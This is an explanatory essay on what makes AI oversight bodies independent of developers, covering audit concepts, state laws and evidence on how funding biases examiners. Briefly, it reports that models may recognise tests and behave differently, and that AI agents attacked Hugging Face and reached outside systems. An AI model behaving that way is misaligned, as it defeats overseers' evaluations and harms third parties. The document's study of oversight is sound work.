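# What makes an AI oversight body independent of AI developers

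## What oversight bodies do and why their independence matters

Frontier developers, or developers for short, are the small number of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An oversight body is any organisation that examines or judges developers, or sets or enforces rules for them. Government institutes, university groups, nonprofits, standards committees and associations that developers fund all do some of this work. Many of these bodies describe themselves as independent. That claim matters because customers, legislators and the public cannot inspect a frontier model's safety themselves, so they rely on the findings of those who have.

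Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) find in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI receives less rigorous scrutiny than company accounts, consumer products and the food supply. In those areas, outside examiners see confidential material and publish conclusions that the public can rely on. The paper also points out that in many older industries, such oversight began only after a major disaster.

### Four functions of oversight

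Setting rules means deciding what developers must do, or what counts as doing it well. Legislatures write the binding rules. Voluntary ones often come from ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations that work through joint technical committees. Their standards include one from 2025 for the firms that audit and certify how organisations manage AI. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. According to ISO's *conformity assessment*, anyone who wants a certificate has to go to an outside certification body.

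Examining means gathering evidence about a model or a company and reporting the findings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does this by testing models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with finding safety problems that developers fixed before releasing the models.

A neutral party sometimes has to settle disputes between a developer and someone else, for example over a finding or access to a file. Courts judge disputes of every kind, but frontier AI has almost no specialised body for this. The nearest existing example is the Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against Meta's content moderation decisions but does not deal with the safety of AI models. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, which started with $130 million over six years. *Key Institutional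 Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that the Board still depends wholly on Meta to keep the trust funded.

Enforcement means imposing consequences for a breach. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he alleges 80 incidents in which the company's systems showed a loss of control. He can bring the case, but a court has to decide it.

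These jobs are best kept separate because people who wrote a rule have some motive to find that it works, and people who carried out an examination are poor judges of whether they did it well. Kalkar and colleagues propose a design in which those who set rules do not apply them, those who apply rules do not police themselves, and an examiner's findings count as evidence for a regulator or court rather than as a verdict. The drawback is that the design involves fifteen kinds of participant, several of which nobody has yet set up. Kalkar and colleagues also acknowledge that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff.

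Most of the bodies whose independence is currently debated only examine AI systems. A body that finds a dangerous flaw can report it if its agreement with the developer allows, but it cannot block a release or fine anyone. It is therefore useful only if other people believe its report.

### First-party, second-party and third-party checks

For example, a dairy farmer who tests milk before selling it carries out a first-party check, because the provider is checking its own product. A processing plant that tests the same milk on arrival carries out a second-party check, because it intends to use the product. A laboratory that neither sells nor buys the milk carries out a third-party check.

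These categories come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checking things against requirements. Under the standard, an outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control still performs a first-party check. Its examples of second parties include regulators who protect consumers, since they represent users. A third party must be independent of the provider and have no user's interest in the product. The standard defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, without mentioning payment.

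Writers on AI have borrowed auditing terms such as "third-party" without agreeing on what they mean, and the disagreement is nearly always about payment. If a developer hires an outside firm to examine its model, *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) would class the result as a second-party audit, because it defines a third party as having no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the same firm an "external" auditor and reserves "third-party" for auditors the company did not hire. *AI auditing* (2024) treats any auditor with a contract as internal. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) goes furthest, classing the work as self-assessment unless there are robust safeguards against conflicts of interest.

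So one firm doing one job can carry four different labels. In the looser usage that prevailed in 2026, a third-party evaluator, or evaluator for short, is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its practices. The term means only that the organisation is outside the developer, so a press release that announces a "third-party assessment" leaves open who chose the assessor and who paid.

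Several of these authors refuse to call a hired examiner a third party because a contract gives the developer leverage over the examiner. But *AI auditing* reports that examiners without a contract typically struggle to get the information they need for a thorough investigation, and that the company can retaliate against them once they publish.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, and has written down the tests it will run to check. An outside body could respond to that promise in at least three ways.

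The oversight body could run an evaluation, which measures some property of a model, a system or the organisation behind it. Here it might measure how much the model helps a person with the relevant laboratory steps. An evaluation needs no pass mark, and someone else may interpret the result.

An oversight body could carry out an audit, which compares what a company does with requirements set in advance. The auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests it had promised, whether it ran them properly, and whether the people who approved the release saw the results. An audit may include evaluations, but it also needs records and interviews. Because an audit depends on its requirements, Brundage and colleagues note, a developer that promises very little can easily get a favourable one. They want auditors to consider outside standards and good practice as well as the company's own claims.

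An oversight body could also issue a certification, a formal third-party statement that the model or the company meets the requirements. When the company makes the same statement about itself, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. Accreditation is a third party's formal statement that a body that does the checking is competent and impartial.

The distinction matters because the public must take more on trust at each step. Readers can question the method of a published evaluation, but a certificate shows them only a passing result. The basis for many AI certificates is still weak. Kalkar and colleagues find that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators exist, and that some questions cannot yet be measured reliably. They also insist that a finding should apply only to one version of a system in one setting, never to a developer or brand in general.

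Audits also vary greatly in how much assurance they provide. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out deliberate and significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two out of reach for now, for technical and organisational reasons. Financial auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the public's belief that an audit guarantees there is no fraud, when the auditor has promised something much narrower. AI audits seem likely to produce a similar gap, perhaps a wider one, since a change to the model can make a sound conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

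### The information gap

An outsider who wants to examine a frontier model usually starts with the finished product, which anyone can question. The outsider cannot see most of what an examiner would want, including versions of the model with the safeguards removed, training records, monitoring logs, past incident reports and minutes of the meetings where executives approved the release. The developer holds all of these. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this is how developers come to control much of the evaluation process, including what gets assessed, who does the testing, what the public learns and how everyone interprets the results.

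Testing the finished product also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk depends on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests may not show how they behave in use. Apollo, an evaluator, was preparing to work inside developers when it published the paper, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the first two points are hard to dispute.

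Some of what an oversight body needs to know about a developer isn't written down, and an examiner who has only documents can check only the answers to questions it thought to ask. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that interviews with employees matter because employees show outsiders the outsiders' own blind spots.

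Outside investigators may still know less than a developer does even after it lets them in. After AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and a researcher from another nonprofit. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to read its commentary with some care, but the admission about the AI agents comes from the investigators' own report.

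The developer does not have all the information, either. Only the organisation using a model, such as a hospital or a benefits office, can record what happens when it is used, and often it records nothing. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which depended on an outside software company for data about its own automated system. When the state's auditors asked for that data, the agency failed to produce a credible and complete set in time.

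The information gap is a bigger problem because developers, who have the better information, also have a stake in the outcome. Brundage and colleagues list what a company can gain from a favourable audit: the trust of business customers, an advantage in government procurement, cheaper insurance and some help in court. They also describe pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow their work or sign off early so that a release stays on schedule. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

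A team that has worked on a model for a year may, in good faith, fail to see what is wrong with it, and an outsider's doubts are useful for that reason alone. Publishing all the evidence would reveal trade secrets and help attackers get around the model's safeguards, so the usual answer is an intermediary who sees the confidential evidence and tells the public what it shows.

The trouble is that the intermediary gets its evidence from the developer. Brundage and colleagues describe the two ends of the problem: a company's own statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outsiders with no conflict of interest often cannot see enough to assess the risk. An examiner who moves towards the evidence tends to move towards the company as well. (The people making this case are not disinterested. The authors of *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce,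 all of which do this kind of work. Their account of the gap agrees with what others report; their view of how much auditing the world needs deserves a little more caution.)

Before 2026, the independence of AI oversight bodies concerned mainly specialists. That changed after the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for much of the industry, and disclosures that other agents had reached outside systems, including an Australian government website. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Anthropic made a similar commitment. Connecticut, Illinois and California also passed laws on independent AI auditors during the year. By November OpenAI had named four outside assessors, and researchers were already complaining that the terms fell short of the promise. Who counted as independent now had legal and commercial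 consequences, but there was no settled definition.

### Who might do the job

Proposals for independent oversight usually involve five kinds of actor. Governments can compel a developer to hand over evidence, and the others can do so only if a government gives them that power. Academia develops testing methods and trains many of the people who use them. Public-interest groups, meaning nonprofits such as METR whose main work is examining AI, have much of the practical experience with frontier models. Standards bodies supply the written requirements that an audit needs to measure against. Civil society, which includes journalists, campaigners and consumer organisations, has exposed serious weaknesses in AI systems from the outside, although *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that such work does not conventionally count as auditing.

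The sixth candidate, and the disputed one, is initiatives funded by the same developers whose conduct is in question. An example is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies.

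## What independence means

None of these six kinds of actor is independent of everyone, and none needs to be. Independence is a relation, so a complete claim of independence includes whom the body is independent of, for what function, and in what respect. For example, a laboratory that tests milk may have no tie to the farm but belong to the supermarket that sells the milk. Shoppers worried about hygiene on the farm can rely on its results, but a farmer arguing with the supermarket about a delivery has reason to doubt them.

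People often call a body independent without saying whom it is independent of. Brundage and colleagues note that companies sometimes describe their internal audit departments as independent because they have some freedom from the product teams. The researchers don't count these departments as independent, since they still belong to the company. Legislators also differ on what independence requires. California requires an evaluator to be independent of the company it assesses. An Ohio bill from December 2025 would license organisations that demonstrate independence from the AI industry, according to Kalkar and colleagues. An evaluator that earned most of its income from Google DeepMind could meet California's requirement when assessing OpenAI, but would probably not meet Ohio's.

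Whether a firm is independent enough depends partly on the job. For example, a firm that designed a developer's safety tests should not audit those tests, but it could still audit a developer it had never advised.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when the evaluators use their own judgement about methods and results and report their findings without undue influence, whether from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power, data and model access. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and have enough institutional stability to keep assessing over time.

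Fathom, an organisation that promotes outside verification of AI, reports in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the field has no shared definition of "independence" or "conflict of interest". (A conflict of interest is a stake or tie that gives someone a reason to judge on something other than the evidence.) Rumman Chowdhury told Fathom that "being a purely independent evaluator is nearly impossible", because the institutions that would support one are incomplete. But an evaluator only needs to be free of the ties that could distort the particular job it is doing.

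### Six respects in which a body can be independent

Money includes fees, grants, and anything else an evaluator would otherwise have to buy, such as computing time. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it runs. They give only partial credit for free computing from a technology company, because the company can withdraw it. One of their examples of a body that controls its agenda but not its resources is AfroBench, a project that tests models on African languages. Its researchers design the evaluation but depend on others for the means to run and sustain it.

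Appointment and removal concern who chooses the body and its leaders, and who can dismiss them. California has created the category of independent verification organisation (IVO), an evaluator that a state agency designates as qualified. A developer cannot revoke that designation, but it can decide which IVO to hire and whether to hire it again, so an IVO may still depend on developers for its income.

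An oversight body controls the agenda when it decides what to examine and what counts as a bad result. Adan and colleagues looked at three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In one, from 2025, staff of Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no published record of them running a model. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed. Both are public bodies, but neither controlled the whole evaluation.

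Access is what an evaluator can see and do. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI's offices, they could tell the public what they had found, but they could not see everything they needed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

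Illinois's new AI law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), gives auditors strong access but not full editorial control, which is the final say over what a report concludes and whether it appears. An auditor is entitled to all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. But the developer publishes the auditor's report and may redact parts of it first, for example to protect trade secrets. The developer may also impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor.

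People who work for an oversight body can have personal ties to a developer, including shares, former jobs, the hope of a future job, and close friendships. A nonprofit might refuse all payments from developers but put a company's former employee in charge of examining it, even though that person still owns shares in the company that will lose value if the report is bad. The nonprofit's accounts would not show this conflict.

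A score out of six would be a misleading measure of a body's independence, because an evaluator with no access has nothing to report, however free it is in other respects. Some strengths partly make up for weaknesses elsewhere. For example, an evaluator who may publish freely can tell readers what the developer withheld. Among the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues examined, those that controlled the design of a test but not the resources were at most partly independent. The sample is small and the classification rests on published documents, but the same problem would arise anywhere, because someone who supplies the only computers can stop the test.

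### Independence in fact and in appearance

A body is independent in fact if the party it judges does not influence its judgement. It is independent in appearance if an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect such influence.

Financial auditors have worked with this distinction for decades. In a speech on the independence of accountants, Cook (1950) recalled an exchange at a Senate hearing. General Carter, a witness for the accountants, had explained that they audit the companies' own financial controllers. Senator Barkley asked who audits the accountants, and Carter replied, "Our conscience." Cook thought this captured much of the idea. He described independence as a state of mind that, in most cases, nobody could clearly demonstrate.

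A regulator cannot enforce a state of mind, so the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also considers whether an auditor appears independent. Under its rule on auditors (17 CFR 210.2-01, in *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*), the SEC will not recognise an accountant as independent of a client if the accountant is incapable of objective and impartial judgement, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude so.

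The test assumes that the imaginary investor knows all the relevant facts, so a rumour, or a suspicion that reading the contract would dispel, does not disqualify an auditor. Hiding a tie does not help either, because the investor is assumed to know about it. Applying the test to AI requires a different imaginary person, since most of the people a frontier model could harm have no money in the company that built it. A hospital buying the model, a legislator and a member of the public might each find different ties suspicious.

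An evaluator can be more or less independent than they appear. One whose brother runs a developer's sales team may write exactly the report she would have written anyway. Another with no visible ties may soften a finding because he hopes the developer will hire him next year.

In releases on its auditor rules, the SEC argues that auditors must appear independent because investors who doubt an auditor's independence will gain little confidence from its opinion and be less likely to buy the company's shares. The same argument applies to AI safety. But appearance rules exclude some honest and capable people, and a company can satisfy them with arrangements that look independent but change nothing.

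Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a firm that sells compliance audits, told Fathom that people will always perceive some loss of impartiality when the client pays the auditor. He proposes accrediting auditors as a remedy. That would help if the accreditor were independent of the firms it accredits, but its independence would also depend on who funds it and who makes its appointments.

### What independence is not

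An oversight body can be independent of developers and still prefer a particular outcome, so independence does not guarantee neutrality. For example, a campaign group that wants to stop the development of advanced AI may take no money from developers, owe them nothing and publish what it likes, but readers would be right to ask whether it would report favorable findings. Kalkar and colleagues worry about this kind of "ideological capture", so they want legislators rather than IVOs to decide which risks justify regulation.

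Competence is the ability to do the work. Cook listed it separately from independence, saying that an accountant needed full knowledge as well as impartiality. The Illinois Act also separates them, requiring demonstrated competence of an auditor in one sentence and restricting financial ties in another. Keeping the terms separate makes it easier to tell whether a body needs more training to fix a lack of skill or a stricter ethics policy to address conflicts of interest. Adan and colleagues instead make the capability to run tests a condition of independent evaluation, and they are right that incompetence can cause dependence.

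Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that others should accept. A private evaluator may be entirely independent of developers and still lack the right to decide for everyone else how much risk of catastrophe is tolerable. An elected legislature has a better claim to make that decision, even though companies lobby it.

Accountability, or having to answer to someone for one's work, conflicts with independence only when a body answers to the party it judges. Under California's law, for example, the state agency that designates IVOs must have procedures for suspending one that misrepresents its findings or keeps poor records. An IVO would thus answer to the state for its assessment of a developer. Carter's accountants had more freedom because they answered only to their consciences, but that gave the public less reason to trust them.

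### Three test cases

Suppose two examiners write identical reports concluding that a model is safe, but the developer paid for one of the reports. If readers could check every step of the evidence and reasoning, the payment would not matter. Usually they cannot, so they have to ask what each examiner would have written if the model had been dangerous.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all models are safe. An examiner under no influence clears 90% of the safe models and, by mistake, 20% of the unsafe ones. An examiner who wants to please the client clears 98% of the safe models and 60% of the unsafe ones. A model cleared by the first examiner has about an 82% chance of being safe, while one cleared by the second has only about a 62% chance, so the same report is weaker evidence of safety when it comes from the second examiner.

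By the same figures, a report that a model is unsafe is stronger evidence when it comes from the eager examiner, who has a reason to report favorably. The chance that the model really is unsafe is then about 95%, compared with about 89% when the report comes from the uninfluenced examiner.

None of this proves that a paid examiner is biased. If payment did not affect judgement, the two sets of figures would be the same and both examiners would be independent in fact. If a reader cannot tell which set applies, the problem is one of appearance. How much payment changes judgement is an empirical question.

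An evaluator could accept nothing from the developer it examines but get all its money from that developer's rivals. It would be independent of the developer but dependent on rivals who would gain from a bad report. They could pay it to look only at the dangers where the developer does worst, so its report could serve them even if every finding were accurate.

Whether an evaluator funded by a developer's rival qualifies as independent depends on the wording of the rule. The Illinois Act prohibits a financial interest between the auditor and the developer, and a rival's grant to the auditor does not obviously give either of them an interest in the other. The SEC's test is broader and considers, among other things, whether a relationship creates a "mutual or conflicting interest" with the client, according to *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) from TXCPA,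 the Texas society of accountants. A competitor's grant could well create a conflicting interest. Readers without a rule to apply would do well to look for confirmation of the evaluator's criticisms and take its praise seriously.

The last case is a regulator that is formally independent of developers but lacks the expertise to understand their documents. Parliament funds it, its head has a fixed term, it can demand any document and publish any finding, and none of its staff has worked in the industry. When a developer sends it thousands of pages of test results, it has to ask the developer's engineers what they mean.

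A regulator can have formal independence from a developer but lack independence in fact. If it does not understand frontier models, its judgement will largely repeat the explanation given by the developer's engineers, which makes it close to useless. The developer has then influenced the result, even without bribing or threatening the regulator. Hiring people who understand these models would make the regulator more competent, but many of them have worked for developers or own shares in them, so it would also create new personal ties.

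### How existing rules word the requirement

The rules for auditors and AI evaluators cover different aspects of independence, and they differ on who decides whether an examiner is good enough. The table compares the SEC's rule with three American laws that are in force or awaiting their start dates, and with the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they will meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

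| Rule | Respects covered | Who decides whether an examiner qualifies | Whether an assessment is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| US auditor rule, 17 CFR 210.2-01 | Money, jobs, business ties and other services to the client, plus a general test | The SEC | Yes, for companies with publicly traded shares |
| Illinois SB 315 | Money and access, part of publication, and disclosure of personal conflicts | The developer at first; a court if the attorney general sues | Yes, every year from 2028 for large developers |
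| California SB 813 | Money, management ties, control over conclusions, and conflicts of interest | The Government Operations Agency | No |
| California AB 1405 | Independence, transparency and integrity in general terms | The state keeps a register | The duty is on auditors, who must register by 2029 |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Independence in general terms | The developer at first, since it must secure the evaluator | Yes for signatories, but signing is voluntary |

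The SEC combines a general standard with a list of specific restrictions. Besides conflicting interests, it considers whether the auditor would be checking its own work, acting as the client's manager or employee, or arguing the client's case. The list covers financial, employment and business relationships, and certain non-audit services. The SEC (2021) acknowledges that it could not foresee every situation, so the general standard applies to whatever the list misses. This is a good way to write such a rule because auditors know in advance that some ties are prohibited, and nobody can escape the rule by inventing a new kind of tie.

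The SEC amended the specific restrictions in 2020 but left the general standard unchanged. The Center for Audit Quality (2021) says that the amendments did not weaken auditor independence and only focused the rule on the ties most likely to threaten it. The Center speaks for audit firms, which benefit from looser restrictions, so its assurance is weak evidence.

Illinois is the only one of these American states that requires developers to be audited. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), identifies the annual audit as the law's main advance on the earlier Californian and New York laws. The audit requirement applies to developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that fails to get the audit faces a penalty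 of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Under the Illinois Act, a developer may pay its auditor, but it may not make payment depend on the audit's result or retain an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other. This is narrower than requiring the auditor to be "financially independent", a phrase that does not appear in the sections of the Act that govern developers. The Act does not define "financial interest" or limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer. An auditor that earned nearly all its income from one developer could argue that an ordinary fee is permitted compensation rather than a prohibited financial interest.

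The Act also does not specify how the auditor is appointed, so the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. No agency has to approve the choice in advance, although the attorney general could argue in court that an audit was not "independent". The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards. A court might decide that this requirement includes some of the accountancy profession's rules on independence, but that will remain unclear until someone brings a case.

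Another weakness is that the developer sets many of the thresholds that its auditor will apply. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which requires, among other things, that the developer follow the safety framework it wrote for itself. The legislature listed the subjects that a framework must cover, so the developer cannot leave out cybersecurity, for example.

California, by contrast, regulates the examiner but does not require developers to be examined. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs. The agency has to consider whether an applicant manages conflicts of interest and is operationally and managerially independent of the company it assesses and that company's affiliates.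 The applicant must also reach its conclusions free of the company's control. An IVO may charge the company "reasonable market rates", but the fee may not depend on the findings.

This wording is better than the Illinois Act's because it addresses control of the judgement itself. But it is only the starting point for criteria that the agency must write with help from working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers have knowledge the agency needs, but they would also be helping to decide who is fit to examine their employers.

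A designated IVO must report each year on changes in its funding that bear on its independence. The agency's procedures for suspending or removing an IVO must consider both conflicts that impair its independence and conduct that "reasonably calls into question" its integrity or objectivity. The second ground is close to a test of whether the IVO appears independent. Developers in California do not have to hire an IVO, but they have some reason to do so. If a developer has an audit under a standard that the agency has identified, and someone later sues over harm from the system, the audit is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

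AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed alongside SB 813, sets up the register of auditors. CIO Dive describes its standards as covering independence, transparency and integrity. Registration lets the public see who offers audits, but people learn much less from a listing than from a decision that a particular auditor is independent of a particular developer.

The European wording is the shortest. Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety and security chapter, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". This treats competence and independence as separate requirements, and "external" rules out the developer's own staff. The sentence itself does not mention fees, shares or who controls the report. Because the developer has to find evaluators who fit the description, it is the first to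 decide what the description means.

The SEC rule, the Illinois Act and SB 813 all let a company choose and pay its own examiner. They are meant to limit the effects of this company-pays model without replacing it. They best cover the aspects of independence that a lawyer can check from a contract or a share register. An examiner's fear of losing next year's work is harder to address in a statute, and none of the three deals with it directly.

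### Shares in the developer and the shortage of experts

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that the lead auditor should hold no shares directly in the developer under audit and should disclose any indirect conflicts. Their rule would let other people working on the audit hold shares if they disclose them.

The proposal from Brundage and colleagues is stricter than the Illinois Act in one way. It would bar a person who owns shares in a developer from leading an audit of that developer. The Act bars a financial interest between the developer and the "third party" it retains, which will usually be a firm, but for the people doing the audit it only requires the report to list their conflicts of interest. A firm with no stake in a developer could apparently appoint a lead auditor who owned shares in the developer, if the report disclosed this.

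The distinction between direct and indirect holdings is necessary because many people own small stakes in many companies through funds. An auditor's pension may include a fund that holds shares in an AI developer, or in a company that has invested in one. Excluding everyone in that position would exclude most people with savings, and a tiny holding in a broad fund is unlikely to affect anyone's judgement. Brundage and colleagues do not resolve harder cases, such as a large stake in a company that owns much of a developer.

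Strict rules can seriously limit the expertise available to an oversight body. Brundage and colleagues observe that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in frontier developers, and that excluding all of them could leave too few people to do the work. Former employees may be unable to sell their shares quickly, because several of the companies are still private. Cooling-off periods, which temporarily bar people who have left a developer from auditing it, raise the same problem. If frontier models change substantially within a year, an expert who waits two years before examining one may have lost much of the knowledge that made her useful.

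Professions outside AI often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist evaluator could hardly avoid exceeding those limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher threshold, though they do not propose a figure. An evaluator could also reduce its dependence on developers by taking on other kinds of client, but it would then be less specialized.

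Their compromise is to set stricter rules for the person leading the audit than for everyone else. A recent employee of the developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, as long as someone who owns no shares in the developer leads the audit and takes responsibility for its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to justify and prominently disclose any departure from normal safeguards. AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluations, also relies on disclosure to handle conflicts of interest.

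The compromise has a loophole, because a lead auditor with no shares could put her name to work done almost entirely by a subcontractor who has many. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. Illinois already requires the signature. Signing gives the lead auditor a reason to read the work carefully, but she may still lack the knowledge to see what an expert subcontractor has left out.

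The shortage of specialists is a good reason to let someone who owns shares in the developer explain how a monitoring system works, or run a test that someone else has designed and can repeat. It is a much weaker reason to let a shareholder decide whether the developer has passed. An audit needs many specialists but only one lead, so barring shareholders from leading audits would exclude few people. The shortage should also ease as more people train for the work, so any rule that relaxes the safeguards for specialists ought to have a review date.

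## How funding influences judgement

The argument that a developer's money distorts an examiner's judgement has five premises:

1. The developer gains from a favourable finding.
2. The examiner needs the developer's money.
3. The developer can withdraw the money or hire someone else.
4. People in that position shade their judgement towards the payer, often without knowing it.
5. Outsiders cannot easily see the shading.

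If all five premises are true, readers should give less weight to favourable findings from a paid examiner. The argument is weaker if any premise is false. For example, an examiner whose client cannot dismiss it has less to fear from writing a critical report, and readers who could tell that a report was slanted would correct for it. Contracts and accounts can show whether an examiner has the incentive to slant its findings. It is harder to find out whether people act on that incentive, and most of the evidence comes from outside AI.

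### The examiner's incentive

Developers have plenty to gain from a good report, including customers, cheaper insurance and some help in court. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that certification under Connecticut's pilot programme would help a company defend itself in court, though it would not fully shield it from liability.

Developers sometimes want criticism, because a private warning about a serious flaw before release can save a company from a disaster. The pressure on evaluators to be lenient is therefore probably strongest in their published conclusions, so a developer's willingness to hear criticism in private does not show that its evaluators' public reports are candid.

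Some evaluators need developers' money more than others. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) observe in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many evaluators are small and so can easily come to depend on the companies whose models they test. But METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. If so, the second premise is false of METR, at least for cash, although a developer still decides whether to give METR access.

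A developer that chooses its examiner can usually choose a different one next time. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. They describe an auditor selected by the audited company as "lenient for re-selection". An auditor appointed by a public body also wants to be chosen again, but has to earn it by doing good work. These are idealised types drawn from earlier research on auditing, and they did not measure how well the regimes worked. Still, the comparison suggests that the power to rehire matters as much as the fee. A developer that signed a long contract it could not cancel would still be paying its examiner, but would have much less influence over what the examiner wrote.

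### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest experimental evidence comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment, which covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat.

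The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and moved 233 to a new one. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* sets out the differences. (J-PAL is a research centre that Duflo co-founded.)

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Source of the fee | The plant | A common pool |
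| Size of the fee | The plant and auditor negotiated it | 45,000 rupees per audit |
| Checks on accuracy | None | Staff of engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

Auditors under the new system knew that someone might repeat their readings, but they didn't know when. The researchers also used these repeat visits, called backchecks, to measure the auditors' accuracy. According to J-PAL, the checkers went to a random subset of plants soon after the auditor had left and used the same technology and procedures to measure six water pollutants and three air pollutants.

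Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figure was typically higher than the one they reported. The new system made auditors more truthful and greatly reduced the share of plants they falsely reported as compliant. The plants under the new system then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false pass. If so, the bad audits had been doing harm.

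The experiment cannot show how much of this came from changing who paid the auditors, because the researchers changed several other things at the same time. An auditor who expects someone to repeat his measurements next week has a good reason to be honest whoever pays him. The new fee also covered the cost of proper measurement and left a modest profit. Under the old system, some auditors may have produced bad numbers because the price they had negotiated was too low to pay for good ones. Random assignment also removed the fear of losing a client, and might have done so even if plants had still paid the fee directly.

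Comparing the first year with the second might help isolate the effect of the bonus. It could not separate the effect of the payment source from the effects of assignment and backchecks, because all three started together. Separating them would have required two groups of plants whose auditors differed only in where their fee came from.

The experiment is strong evidence for the whole package of reforms, but weaker evidence against client payment itself. There are two other reasons to be careful about applying it to AI. First, a second person can measure how much sulphur dioxide a chimney emits, but experts may disagree about whether a model's answers would help an attacker. Second, reporting a number just under the limit when the real one is over it looks more like deliberate falsification than unconscious bias. The experiment does show that outsiders can detect bias if someone pays to repeat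 the measurements.

### Drug studies and their sponsors

Medical research is a better guide to how money affects people who mostly follow the rules. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding.

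Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as studies without industry money to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 studies without industry money reported that it worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). For results about harm, the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, which is too wide to conclude much either way.

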